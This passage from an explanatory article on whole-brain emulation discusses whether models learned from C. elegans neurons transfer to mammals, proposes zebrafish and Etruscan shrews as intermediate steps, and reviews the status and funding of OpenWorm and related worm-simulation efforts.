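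It's much less clear that a translation learned in a worm would hold in a mammal. Mammalian cortical neurons fire millisecond spikes, which most worm neurons don't. A worm synapse has about half as many kinds of protein on its receiving side as a mammalian one, so a mammalian synapse will contain many proteins whose effects the system has no data on. Data from a worm neuron with 30 inputs also can't show how a cell combines 10,000. Haspel and colleagues are aware of at least some of these differences, and suggest adding data from human brain organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown in the laboratory, where experimenters can still establish causes by stimulation. Organoids would supply human synapses and spiking cells, though presumably not the mature wiring of an adult brain.

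The plan also calls for expanding worms after recording them, which Zanichelli and colleagues say remains difficult because the worm's tough outer layer often keeps the labels out.

Working through intermediate species would make the jump from worm to mouse smaller. Larval zebrafish are nearly transparent, and Collins thinks they could soon have their own version of the worm project. Collins also proposes the Etruscan shrew, a mammal with a brain about a sixth the size of a mouse's. Its cortex is less than half a millimetre thick, so two-photon microscopes can image its full depth in a living animal. If a translation learned in worms and fish could predict how shrew neurons respond to stimulation before anyone had stimulated them, the case for trusting it in the mouse would be much stronger. If it failed, mammals would need their own perturbation data.

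### Where the worm projects stand

People have tried to simulate the worm for decades, mostly without the data this calculation requires. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes an early model whose builders used machine learning to choose each neuron's values so that the simulated worm reacted to a poke like a real one. Many other values might have worked equally well. OpenWorm, an open-source project launched in 2011, included much more biological detail, but had to base the properties of many ion channels on related channels in other animals. Haspel and colleagues praise the project and conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along".

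OpenWorm is still active, and in February 2026 it published a roadmap from its current simulation of 302 neurons to a complete organism of 959 cells (OpenWorm, 2026). The roadmap refers to design documents numbered up to 24, but only the first had been posted on the project's site, and the rest were drafts. In May, John White, who led the original mapping of the worm's wiring, gave the project his share of a scientific prize. *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* (Stephen, 2026), a message to the project's mailing list, describes this as the largest single gift in the project's history, which suggests that its budget has been small.

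The stimulation project has strong advocates but, as far as I can tell, no dedicated organisation. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the worm had no focused research organisation (a kind of non-profit set up to do one large engineering-heavy project). The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues for the plan again. It says the existing datasets are too small for a whole-worm model and hard to combine because they come from different animals. It proposes testing the model by knocking out an ion channel or stimulating a neuron in the simulation, then doing the same to a real worm.

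The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* quotes Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Edward Boyden's laboratory, who considers the worm the most promising path to whole brain emulation. Deng says people in Silicon Valley lean forward at the mention of emulation, while people in Boston tend to look suspicious.
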